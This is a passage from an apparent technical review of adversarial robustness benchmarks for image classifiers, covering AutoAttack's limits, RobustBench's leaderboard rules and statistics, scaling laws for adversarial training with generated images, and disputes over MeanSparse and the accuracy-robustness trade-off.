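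Suppose the attacker can change one input value by up to 2 in either direction. Near the original value, an increase of one unit lowers the correct class's score by 3 and the wrong class's score by 1, so the margin loss rises by 2 and the attack increases the value. But the correct class's score soon levels off, and at +2 the network still classifies the input correctly. If the attacker had followed only the wrong class's score and decreased the value, that score would have overtaken the correct class's score before −2. Restarting nearby does not help much, because the same steep gradient leads the attack to increase the value again.

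Their margin decomposition attack splits each run into two stages. The first stage uses only one term of the margin loss, either raising the wrong class's score or lowering the correct one's, and alternates between the two across restarts. The second stage continues from where the first ended, using the full margin loss.

Ma and colleagues tested 17 defences based on adversarial training. On six of them, their attack lowered accuracy by over two points more than the best other single attack did. They also report that combining their attack with others produced a stronger attack than AutoAttack on most of the models. They identify label smoothing, which trains a network towards targets below full confidence, as a major cause of the imbalance. The usual checks for masked gradients do not detect this imbalance.

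The finding matters most for unusual training methods. On four defences with strongly imbalanced gradients, including feature scattering and bilateral training, PGD worked better when it only raised the wrong class's score and ignored the correct class's, while the full loss worked better on a network with standard PGD training. AutoAttack had already lowered the published figures for those four defences by 23 to 40 points, so it had exposed most of the problem, though not necessarily all.

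For ordinary adversarially trained networks, adding another strong attack to AutoAttack usually lowers measured accuracy very little. Croce and colleagues list three leading CIFAR-10 networks whose developers tested them with both AutoAttack and MultiTargeted. Adding MultiTargeted lowered accuracy by 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points. Croce and colleagues say they will replace AutoAttack if another attack that needs no tuning does consistently better on many models with a similar amount of computation.

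### Is 8/255 too generous?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that a budget of 8/255 lets AutoAttack change images so much that a simple detector could reject them, and that results on tiny CIFAR-10 images do not carry over to larger ones.

Their detector uses a Fourier transform to break an image down into coarse and fine patterns. It measures the strength of each pattern and feeds the results to a standard classifier trained to tell altered images from originals. They count an attack as successful only if the network misclassifies the image and the detector misses the alteration.

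Lorenz and colleagues found that all the attacks fooled their undefended CIFAR-10 network on at least 95% of images. One version of the detector caught every AutoAttack example but missed 53.33% of the examples from DeepFool and 42.67% of those from the CW attack, both of which look for the smallest change that fools the network. On ImageNet images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, it missed 11% of the AutoAttack examples, compared with 4.33% at 64 by 64. Lowering the perturbation budget did not make AutoAttack competitive with the other two attacks.

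This is a reasonable objection to treating a leaderboard score as a measure of security in practice, but it does not show that AutoAttack miscounts the images that have an adversarial example within the budget. The threat model treats all changes within the budget equally, so AutoAttack is not designed to make small or inconspicuous ones. The attacks in this experiment were also not designed to avoid the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could include it in the loss, so these detection rates are weak evidence of how often it would catch an adaptive attack.

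The choice of network also matters, because an undefended network makes errors after tiny changes, so DeepFool and CW could fool it almost invisibly. Adversarial training removes many of these errors, so an attacker needs larger changes, which may be easier to detect. Lorenz and colleagues did not test any adversarially trained networks.

Croce and colleagues had already conceded that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. They regard robustness to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient. They defend the budgets on the grounds that researchers had already adopted them and that changes within them should not alter an image's true label. Their benchmark also includes ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255.

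### The same attack in different software

AutoAttack's fixed settings make results comparable only if everyone runs the same program. Cinà and colleagues examined this with AttackBench, which compares 102 attack implementations on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one public library, AdvLib, and 26% in another, ART. The original code was about as strong as the AdvLib version.

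These percentages measure optimality, not robust accuracy. For each network, AttackBench plots accuracy against perturbation size for every attack. It then builds a combined curve from the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each size. An attack scores 100% if its curve matches the combined one, and less as the area between the two grows. The final score is the average over the networks, so attacks that work well on only a few of them score lower.

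AttackBench gives every attack the same number of forward and backward passes, and keeps the best perturbation the attack found even if it ended on a worse one. Under these conditions, Auto-PGD was among the four best attacks on both datasets, although it took more computation than one of the attacks that performed most similarly. A perfect score would not prove that an attack finds every error, because the combined curve includes only errors that at least one of the 102 implementations found.

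A paper that reports a test with "Auto-PGD" may therefore have used a strong attack or a very weak one. Cinà and colleagues also found implementations that crashed under certain conditions, and they recommend that researchers check the code before relying on it.

### Shortened versions of the standard test

Researchers also change AutoAttack to save time. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it on 1,024 validation images, which is too few to distinguish neighbouring entries on a leaderboard.

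*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) changed more of the procedure. It left out FAB, reduced the gradient-based attacks from 100 steps to 40, and used a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Its scores were about 0.5 points higher than the same networks' scores on the public leaderboard, because the shorter attack failed on some borderline images.

Wang argues that the shortened test does not affect the paper's comparisons, because every model was tested with the same settings. The paper proposes replacing the last layer of a robust network with one that compares distances to typical examples of each class, and reports gains of 1.6 to 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 to 1.8 on CIFAR-100. Errors in the test would cancel out if they were equal for both kinds of network, but they may not be. The new layer makes abrupt choices that block gradients, so Wang attacked it through two substitute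 models and with Square Attack, while the original networks could be attacked directly. If the indirect attacks missed more errors, the reported gains are too large. The smallest gain, 0.4 points, is also less than the half point that the shortened test added.

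## RobustBench as a shared leaderboard and store of pretrained models

AutoAttack gave researchers a common attack, but a score still depends on the dataset, the perturbation budget and the test images. Outsiders also need the network's weights to check a score fully. RobustBench standardizes the test conditions and distributes the weights of many of the networks it ranks. By 2021, Croce and colleagues had collected more than 120 evaluations and over 80 downloadable models.

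### Fixed tasks and one default test

Each RobustBench ranking covers one dataset and one type of perturbation. The l-infinity budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The l2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Separate rankings cover ordinary image damage such as fog.

AutoAttack is the default test for norm-bounded changes. Testing a wide CIFAR-10 network with it took 11.8 hours on one GPU, so the organisers test ImageNet networks on a fixed random sample of 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images. Some of these networks take larger images than others, which gives an attacker more values to change. The organisers apply the same perturbation budget to all ImageNet networks and treat resolution as a design choice, like the architecture.

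Anyone who submits a network must provide a public paper and the weights, though the weights can stay private. The organisers then run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a score they have not checked, but they mark it as unverified.

Several of these choices respond to problems with earlier benchmarks. DEEPSEC, for example, averaged results over several attacks. If one attack leaves 90% accuracy and another leaves 10%, the average is 50%, but an attacker would use the second. RobustML collected claims and outside re-tests but ran no attacks of its own, and few people sent in re-tests.

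### Three admission rules

Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that a standard attack has a reasonable chance of testing properly. They set three rules:

- The gradient with respect to the image must generally be non-zero. This excludes thermometer encoding and other defences that round their inputs. An attacker could search without gradients, but such searches are usually weaker. BPDA can get past the rounding, but it needs a suitable stand-in for each defence.
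- The classifier must always give the same output for the same image. This excludes random resizing and diffusion purifiers that add random noise. Averaging gradients over random draws doesn't always produce a strong enough attack, and robust accuracy is harder to define when predictions change between attempts.
- The classifier must not run an optimisation loop when it makes a prediction. This excludes Defense-GAN, which searches for a generated digit close to the input. Computing gradients through such a search is difficult or very expensive.

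The organisers acknowledge that their rules could discourage research on excluded defences. They also concede that randomness can improve robustness and that some mathematical guarantees depend on it. They argue that defences cannot yet be compared reliably without the rules, and promise to relax them once good standard tests exist for the excluded methods. DiffPure's measured accuracy fell sharply once researchers computed better gradients, which supports the organisers' caution.

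A different objection follows from Tramèr and colleagues' view that no automated tool can replace an attack designed by hand for each defence. For example, the network that keeps only the largest values in each layer met the admission rules, yet AutoAttack greatly overestimated its accuracy. A network can have non-zero gradients that still lead an attacker in the wrong direction.

In the late-2020 edition of RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, Croce and colleagues argued that the restrictions made it possible to estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks. They softened this claim in the later version of the same passage, which reads "mostly without adaptive attacks".

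### The best known robust accuracy

The 2020 edition had a single column for robust accuracy. Later editions have one column for the AutoAttack result and another for the lowest accuracy from any listed test, and they rank networks by the second.

MixedNUTS combines the outputs of an accurate ordinary network and a robust one without training them further. *Initial Query*, a language-model test that reproduces the CIFAR-10 leaderboard from 2024, lists it with 95.19% clean accuracy and 70.08% under AutoAttack. The MixedNUTS developers also ran an adaptive version of AutoAttack, which lowered robust accuracy to 69.71%. The difference is only 37 images, but AutoAttack's warning for unreliable results had not appeared. Reporting such a test gives readers a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy, although the reported score is slightly lower.

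The two columns differ for 14 of the 95 entries in that copy. In 11 cases the difference is at most 0.13 points and arises because developers ran MultiTargeted as well as AutoAttack. The largest differences are 7.08 points for a network with a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation, and 11.10 points for the network that keeps only the largest values.

The columns are identical for the other 81 entries, but this doesn't mean that anyone tried a stronger attack and failed. The warning column also reads "Unknown" for about a third of the entries. Even published results can be missing. The 2020 edition gave one network's accuracy as 52.81%, from the network's own paper, while the 2024 copy gives AutoAttack's slightly higher 52.84% in both columns.

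The ranking compares networks that have been tested to different extents. A team that attacks its own network harder can rank below a team that ran only AutoAttack. This uneven testing matters more for unusual designs than for ordinary adversarially trained networks.

One entry also has a proven lower bound on its robust accuracy. It is a small network trained for mathematical verification, with 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its developers can prove 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 40 images. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

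### Networks built from other networks

Researchers can load a RobustBench model with two lines of code, then attack it, retrain it or add a new component without first having to adversarially train a model themselves. But a new component can make a network harder to attack without making it more robust.

The neural ODE defence modified a published network that had 92.23% clean accuracy and 66.56% robust accuracy. The modified network reached 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have put it first even on the 2024 list, but AutoAttack flagged the result as potentially unreliable. Because the original weights were public, evaluators could run Auto-PGD on the original network and transfer the adversarial examples to the modified one. Together with AutoAttack, these examples lowered the modified network's accuracy to 64.20%, below the original's 66.56%.

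MeanSparse also modifies trained networks, by suppressing small variations in their internal values. On one CIFAR-10 network, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the project's later table lists 68.94% for the modified version. Croce and colleagues list six MeanSparse networks across four tasks, each with robust accuracy 0.3 to 2.1 points lower than the listed network with the matching architecture. The originals may not have been tested with equally strong attacks, so these gaps do not prove that MeanSparse reduces robustness, but they give little support to the claim that it helps.

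Reuse also makes the leaderboard look more varied than it is. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) considered the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models but excluded seven that were not independent of the networks in their main experiment. Two were the same networks, two were smaller versions of them, and three used those networks' weights. If related entries share a weakness, their similar scores do not independently confirm that they are robust.

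### Transfer learning and comparisons across many models

Some researchers also want robust networks for transfer learning, which means retraining all or part of a trained network for a new task, usually with fewer images. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman et al., 2020) found that robust ImageNet networks often gave better results on new tasks than ordinary ones, even though they are less accurate on ImageNet itself. RobustBench lists the paper's robust ResNet-50 at 64.02% clean accuracy, compared with 76.52% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

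A common store also makes it practical to look for patterns across dozens of networks. Croce and colleagues used it to study calibration, or how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the average mismatch was 4 percentage points for an ordinary network and 21 for networks trained for l-infinity robustness, with a maximum of 70. Most of the robust networks were underconfident. Rescaling the class scores reduced the mismatch but did not remove it.

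They also found that robustness varied greatly between classes and was especially low for deer under l-infinity attacks. In another test, they tried to tell whether an image had been in a network's training set. Their success depended mainly on the gap between training and test accuracy, not on robustness itself. Early stopping may therefore reduce this privacy risk as well as robust overfitting.

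### Do robust networks see what people see?

Reznik and colleagues asked whether robust ImageNet classifiers divide images into categories as people do. They took four robust networks, two from RobustBench, and searched the inputs of an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures to which two networks confidently gave different labels, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judgements per picture.

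Each of the four networks matched individual participants' choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority choice of the other participants matched those individual choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The average over the four networks had to be about 50%, because the two networks always chose opposite labels and so exactly one of them agreed with each participant. The individual figures, all near 50%, do show that none of the four was consistently closer to human judgement than the others.

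The 17 additional networks from RobustBench provide a better test, because the researchers did not use them to make or select the pictures. These networks agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust training therefore did not give the networks human-like category boundaries. But the pictures were generated to confuse robust classifiers, so the gap could be much smaller on ordinary photographs.

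### Public models as a source of attacks

Attackers can also download robust networks and use them for transfer attacks. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) measured how well adversarial examples made on such networks transfer. They used their own collection of 36 network designs, each trained once in the ordinary way and once adversarially with the free method.

The main comparison used adversarial examples built on four small networks of each kind and tested on eight larger networks of each kind. The examples came from 2,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of 16/255 and an attack designed to transfer well between architectures. The table shows accuracy under this attack.

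| Source of the adversarial examples | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust networks | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary networks | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Examples from robust networks did more damage to both kinds of target. Awad and colleagues suggest that robust networks learn similar features and so share weaknesses. They also highlight the difference between 13.16% for robust networks attacking each other and 32.88% for ordinary ones, but this comparison is less reliable because robust networks usually have lower clean accuracy, so part of the difference could have existed before the attack. Comparing the two rows within one column avoids this problem.

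The budget is also four times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, so the 13.16% does not show how these networks would perform at that smaller budget.

Croce and colleagues had also found that adversarial examples transfer well between robust networks, but only weakly from robust networks to ordinary ones. The studies used different networks and attack settings, which might explain the disagreement. Both support Kannan and colleagues' advice to test a robust defence with adversarial examples made on an adversarially trained network.

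### What half a percentage point means

A score from 10,000 images is an estimate of how a network would do on other images of the same kind. If the true robust accuracy is 70% and the images are a random sample, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0046

or about 0.46 percentage points. Roughly 95% of such samples would give a score between 69.1% and 70.9%.

The first two networks on the 2024 list scored 71.07% and 70.69%, a gap of 38 images. Both were tested on the same images, so an unusually easy sample would raise both scores and affect the gap less than if each network had been tested on its own random sample. With separate samples, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.64 points, and the gap could easily be chance.

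The gap depends only on images where exactly one network is robust. Let b be the number of images where only the first network is robust, and c the number where only the second is. For n images, the gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately √(b + c)/n when b and c are similar. The first two rows below are hypothetical, and the third is what we would expect if the networks' errors were unrelated.

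| Images on which only one network is robust | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.20 points | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 points | 1.2 |
| About 4,100 | 0.64 points | 0.6 |

The more similar two networks' errors are, the smaller the difference in score that a test can detect. The leaderboard shows only total scores, but anyone with both sets of weights can count the examples on which the networks disagree.

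Two of the ImageNet networks in Reznik and colleagues' study show the effect of testing models on the same images. On a sample of 1,000 images, Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L had clean accuracies of 79.7% and 78.8%. On RobustBench's 5,000 images, they had 78.92% and 78.02%. Both scored about 0.8 points higher on the smaller sample, so the gap between them stayed at 0.9 points. Under AutoAttack, however, the gap was 2.2 points on the smaller sample and 1.1 on the larger one.

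AutoAttack's randomness adds very little error. When Croce and colleagues repeated the attack on a CIFAR-10 network with four random seeds, the results had a standard deviation of only 0.016 points. But training runs also vary, and a leaderboard entry usually represents one trained network, so a small lead does not show that its training method is better.

The first two networks in RobustBench's later ImageNet table scored 59.68% and 59.56%, a difference of six images. Software can matter as much, since Croce and colleagues found that changing versions could alter the same network's clean accuracy by up to eight images. They therefore fixed the software versions for their tests.

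### One set of test images

These calculations assume that nobody used the test images to choose the network. CIFAR-10's test images and AutoAttack are both public, so a team can try many versions of a defence on the exact test that will determine its rank. Even if every team tests only once, researchers tend to build on earlier methods that scored well on those images.

Croce and colleagues tested the networks in their collection on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images collected to resemble CIFAR-10. Networks with higher robust accuracy on the original images also tended to have higher robust accuracy on the new ones, which is good evidence that the large differences on the leaderboard are real. But the networks varied widely in robustness, so this correlation could hold even if every score were a little too high or neighbouring entries were in the wrong order.

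A secret test set would make this kind of selection harder, but the organisers would have to collect new images and run every test, and outsiders could no longer reproduce the scores on their own.

### One budget or a range

CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is by far the largest category in the collection. In 2021 it accounted for 39 of the 75 downloadable models in the norm-bounded categories. In the project's later table it accounts for 76 of 165, a slightly smaller share. The number of ImageNet models has grown from 5 to 30.

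Ranking networks at a single budget can be misleading. Suppose one network has 60% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 25% at 12/255, while another has 58% and 40%. The first ranks higher on RobustBench, but the second is much more robust to slightly larger changes. The 2017 MNIST network was similarly weak just above its training budget.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong et al., 2020) plots accuracy against perturbation size. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu et al., 2023) uses similar curves for ImageNet networks. The curves show sudden drops in accuracy and the perturbation sizes at which one network overtakes another. However, they do not provide a single ranking, and testing each perturbation size separately multiplies the computation.

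A curve is also only as accurate as the attack used to produce it. Croce and colleagues criticise Dong and colleagues for leaving out some of the best defences and attacks, and note that some of Dong and colleagues' results were higher than those in the original papers. Running a strong attack at several budgets would combine the advantages of both designs. An attack that finds the smallest successful change to each image could produce the whole curve in one run.

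Seven CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench's 2024 list use a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255, as their footnotes state. This gives them a slight advantage.

### Updates since 2024

RobustBench appears to have slowed down. In a February 2026 record of its code repository, the last change dates from roughly early 2025, and the newest paper in the model tables is from September 2024. The project still received new submissions and code changes in the year before the record, so it had not been inactive for long. There is no clear evidence of new entries since then.

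Researchers still use the models and scores, for example in the 2026 studies by Wang and by Reznik and colleagues. The existing entries remain useful for comparison because their weights do not change. But a new defence that beats the top entry on the leaderboard may not beat the most robust network published by late 2026.

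## More data, generated images and larger networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

On RobustBench's main task, CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.04% for the 2017 network to 75.28% in 2024. Most of the rise came from more training images, larger networks and better training settings. The last increase came from MeanSparse, which modifies an already trained network, but stronger attacks cast doubt on that increase.

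All the networks in the table are WideResNets, which are residual networks named by their depth and width. A 34-10 network has 34 layers and ten times the usual number of filters.

| Training | Network | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 2017 | 34-10 | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 34-10 | 53.08% |
| Extra photographs, 2019 | 28-10 | 59.53% |
| Extra photographs and new settings, 2020 | 70-16 | 65.87% |
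| Generated images, 2023 | 70-16 | 70.69% |
| More generated images, 2024 | 94-16 | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse added, 2024 | 94-16 | 75.28% |

### Why robustness takes more examples

Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018 that a robust classifier needs more training examples than an ordinary one. A linear model shows how this can happen.

Suppose each input has 10,000 values. Every value is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5. The classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. It learns the weights by reversing the sign of the second class's training examples and then averaging all the examples. The ideal weights are all 1, but after a single training example each weight is 1 plus noise with the same standard deviation of 5.

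On a new input from the first class, the score is still about 10,000, give or take 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. The errors in the weights are positive about as often as negative, so they mostly cancel. An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.5 prevents this cancellation by moving every input value against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights. The absolute weights average about 4.1, so the score drops by about 20,000 and the classifier is almost always wrong.

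With 25 training examples, the noise in each weight falls to 1 and the average absolute weight to about 1.2. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,800, leaving it well above zero, whereas the classifier trained on one example had high clean accuracy but was not robust.

### Photographs labelled by a classifier

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and labelling more by hand is slow. Carmon and colleagues (*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, 2019) used an ordinary classifier to label extra photographs, then used these pseudo-labels in adversarial training. Some pseudo-labels are wrong, but a network can still learn from those images to keep its predictions the same under attack. Their network reached 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack, 6.5 points more than the TRADES network, which had more layers.

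Gowal and colleagues reached 65.87% in 2020 with a larger network and careful tuning. The late-2020 leaderboard on RobustBench makes it possible to estimate how much each change contributed:

| Network and images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 28-10, extra photographs, 2019 settings | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 28-10, extra photographs, 2020 settings | 89.48% | 62.76% |
| 70-16, extra photographs, 2020 settings | 91.10% | 65.87% |
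| 70-16, CIFAR-10 only, 2020 settings | 85.29% | 57.14% |

The new settings added 3.2 points and the larger network another 3.1. Training the larger network without the extra photographs lowered robust accuracy by 8.7 points and clean accuracy by 5.8 points. Extra images also raised the robust accuracy of a 70-16 network under an l2 budget of 0.5, from 74.50% to 80.53%.

The size of each contribution depends on the order of the changes, because they affect one another. Adversarial weight perturbation, which reduces overfitting by attacking the weights as well as the images, raised TRADES by 3.1 points when training used only CIFAR-10 images. Among 28-10 networks trained with extra photographs, the one that also used weight perturbation scored 60.04%, only half a point more than Carmon and colleagues' network. The extra photographs had probably already removed much of the overfitting that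 weight perturbation is designed to prevent.

Larger networks also seem to need more images. Trained on CIFAR-10 alone, a 34-20 network scored 56.82%, almost as much as the 70-16 network. But the 34-20 network is also large, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison between the 70-16 network and a 28-10 network would be.

### Images from a diffusion model

Wang, Pang and colleagues (*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, 2023) replaced the extra photographs with images from a diffusion model. The model learns from CIFAR-10's own training images and generates new images of a requested class, so each one has a label. A 70-16 network trained this way reached 70.69% robust accuracy, 4.8 points more than Gowal and colleagues had reached with photographs and a network of the same size.

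A generator trained on 50,000 images can supply tens of millions of variations, so the classifier rarely trains on the same image twice and has less opportunity to memorise it. The variations can add only a little information about a class such as cats beyond what the original images show.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness depends on network size and on the number and quality of generated images. They measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when the statistics match. Their seven sets of images had FIDs from 35.54 (worst) to 1.65 (best). They trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million images, in most cases showing each image only once.

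Every run used the TRADES loss and a 10-step PGD search. If one forward pass counts as one unit of computation, an ordinary training step takes about 3 units, and a training step in these runs takes 27. The PGD search uses 21 of those units, including a pass on the clean image, and computing the loss and updating the weights uses the other 6.

### A formula for size, data and quality

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images. With their constants, it is

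L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third is a floor that neither can lower. Poorer images raise this floor and also leave less for additional images to improve. A separate straight-line fit converts the loss into accuracy:

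accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

The record network had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million samples. With an FID of 1.65, the formula's three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, which gives a predicted accuracy of about 74%. The measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the formula predicts accuracy under 40-step PGD, which is usually about one point higher than under AutoAttack, and the record network also trained on some real images.

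Doubling both the network and the data would take four times the computation and, by this formula, add only about 1.5 points. Even with unlimited network size and data, images of this quality would limit accuracy to about 84%. Perfect images would raise that limit to about 90%.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and number of images. With high-quality images, the two should grow at about the same rate, so 100 times the computation means roughly ten times as many weights and ten times as many images. With the worst images, a simpler fit gives a network almost 30 times as large and only 3.5 times as many images for the same increase in computation.

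By this measure, the 70-16 network of 2023 was too large for the computation spent on it. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training an 82-8 network with the same computation, less than a third of the weights and more images. The smaller network scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. Another team had raised the 2023 result to only 71.07% by redesigning the network.

A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7%, which beat the 2023 record. The network that reached 73.71% used one real image for every seven generated ones. Its 500 million training samples included repeats because the generators had produced only 300 million different images.

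Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, even with a perfect image generator, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. The record run took a little over 10^21 operations. With about 7,000 times as many, or 10^25, their formula predicts accuracy of about 80% with an existing generator and 86% with a perfect one.

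These predictions extend far beyond the experiments, so small errors in the constants matter more. A second formula fitted to the same experiments has a slightly higher floor, which lowers the ceiling from 90% to about 87%. Both formulas describe WideResNets trained with one method on one dataset. A better training method could change the constants, so the ceiling applies only to the current approach.

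### Attacks that also fool people

AutoAttack fooled the 73.71% network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. To find out whether people could still recognise these images after the attack, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 label the altered versions. The three team members then labelled the originals.

On average, the people correctly labelled about 64% of the altered images, and GPT-4 correctly labelled 44%. If people also recognised all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.46%.

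Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four labellers, or one with high confidence, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network. The attack had changed these images enough to look like another animal or object, for example by adding features of a bird or a deer.

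This undermines a common justification for the 8/255 budget, that changes within it should not alter an image's true label. It also suggests that no classifier should score 100% on this test. The same problem could affect training. In one example, the 10-step training attack changed a picture of a horse so that it could show either a horse or a dog, but the training label was still "horse".

The attack was designed to fool the network, so the human figure does not measure how well people resist attacks. An attack designed for people might fool them more often. The three participants were colleagues, and they did not recognise all the originals either, so some of their errors came from small, unclear pictures. The close match between their 90% and the formula's ceiling may be a coincidence, especially since the second formula gives 87%.

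Without the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%. But all of those images had fooled this network, so removing them could only raise its score. The filtered test would be unfair to other networks, because AutoAttack alters the images differently for each one. To make it fair, people would need to check the altered images for each network.

Whether an attack fools people also depends on the network used to create it. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made to fool ordinary networks generally fooled people only when those people had little time to look. Images made to fool robust networks can mislead people even without a time limit, so attackers could use a more robust network to create images that deceive both machines and people.

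### MeanSparse and the disputed record

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) changes a network after adversarial training. It freezes the weights, runs the training images through the network once, and records the mean and standard deviation of the values in each channel (the output of one filter). Just before each activation function, the modified network then replaces every value close to its channel's mean with the mean itself and leaves other values unchanged.

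Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1, and the width of the band is 0.2 standard deviations. Any value between 0.2 and 0.6 becomes 0.4, while 0.7 remains 0.7. Amini and colleagues argue that small differences around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them. They try several widths and, among those that do not noticeably lower clean accuracy, keep the one with the highest robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy hardly changed with widths below 0.25 standard deviations.

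The best scores under AutoAttack were as follows.

| Dataset and l-infinity budget | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The CIFAR-10 network has the same 94-16 design as Bartoldson and colleagues' record network and scores 1.6 points higher. However, the operation also blocks gradients, because its output does not change with the input inside the band. Amini and colleagues explain that most values lie near the mean, so the operation would prevent ordinary training, and they add it only after training.

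Some of the gain under AutoAttack could come from gradient masking. Amini and colleagues tested an adaptive attack, but only on a ResNet-18, which is much smaller than the networks with the record scores.

RobustBench's later tables place every MeanSparse network below its unmodified counterpart, so 73.71% is a more reliable record for CIFAR-10 than 75.28%, and 59.68% is more reliable for ImageNet than 62.12%.

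Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still names MeanSparse as the most robust entry on RobustBench for all three datasets, because the comparison uses AutoAttack scores.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy can be inherent and not just a result of poor training.

Suppose the correct label is +1 or −1. One input matches the label 95% of the time, and the attacker cannot change it enough to reverse its sign. Another 10,000 inputs each equal 0.03 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of these predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but their average has the correct sign about 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier would use this average.

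An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift the mean of each weak input from 0.03 to −0.03, and the average of the weak inputs then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. A robust classifier has to rely on the single strong input, which limits its clean accuracy to 95%. More training images would not help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the inputs themselves.

Wang describes a similar conflict in a network's last layer. A layer that reacts strongly to small differences in its input can separate similar classes, but it also reacts strongly to an attack. Wang compares the usual layer, which multiplies features by weights, with one that measures distances to a typical example of each class, and finds that a small change usually alters the second layer's output by a smaller percentage. This does not by itself make the second layer more robust, because both layers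 always choose the same class if the weights or typical examples for all the classes have the same length.

Pang and colleagues replied in 2022 that a different definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy. Others have tried to reduce the drop in clean accuracy through training. The CIFAR-10 results partly support them. Extra photographs raised both clean and robust accuracy in the 70-16 network, and the network with 73.71% robust accuracy classifies 93.68% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 87.14% for the 2017 network. At least part of the early drop therefore came from a shortage of data. There may still be an inherent trade-off, because an ordinary network might also gain from the extra images.

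Bunzel measured the remaining loss in clean accuracy for 186 robust networks on RobustBench by comparing their accuracy with published figures for ordinary networks. The table gives the average differences in percentage points.

| Dataset and norm | Best ordinary network | Matched design | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
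| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

The comparison with the best ordinary network reflects differences in design as well as the accuracy lost to robustness, so the other two columns are more informative. About half of the matches are approximate. For example, Bunzel had no published accuracy for an ordinary 70-16 network, so it used 95.34%, the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a smaller 40-8 network. The larger network would probably be more accurate, which would make the true loss of accuracy larger.

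The approximate matches for CIFAR-100 look less reliable. Bunzel puts the MeanSparse network's 75.13% accuracy at 20.21 points below its match, which implies that the match had 95.34%. The 40-8 network has the same figure on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset, so the figure was probably copied to the wrong task. The exact matches avoid this problem, but there are only ten of them.

Even exact matches do not isolate the effect of adversarial training. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks used additional data, while many of the figures for ordinary networks come from older papers and standard training recipes. With the same data and more modern training, the ordinary networks might be further ahead.

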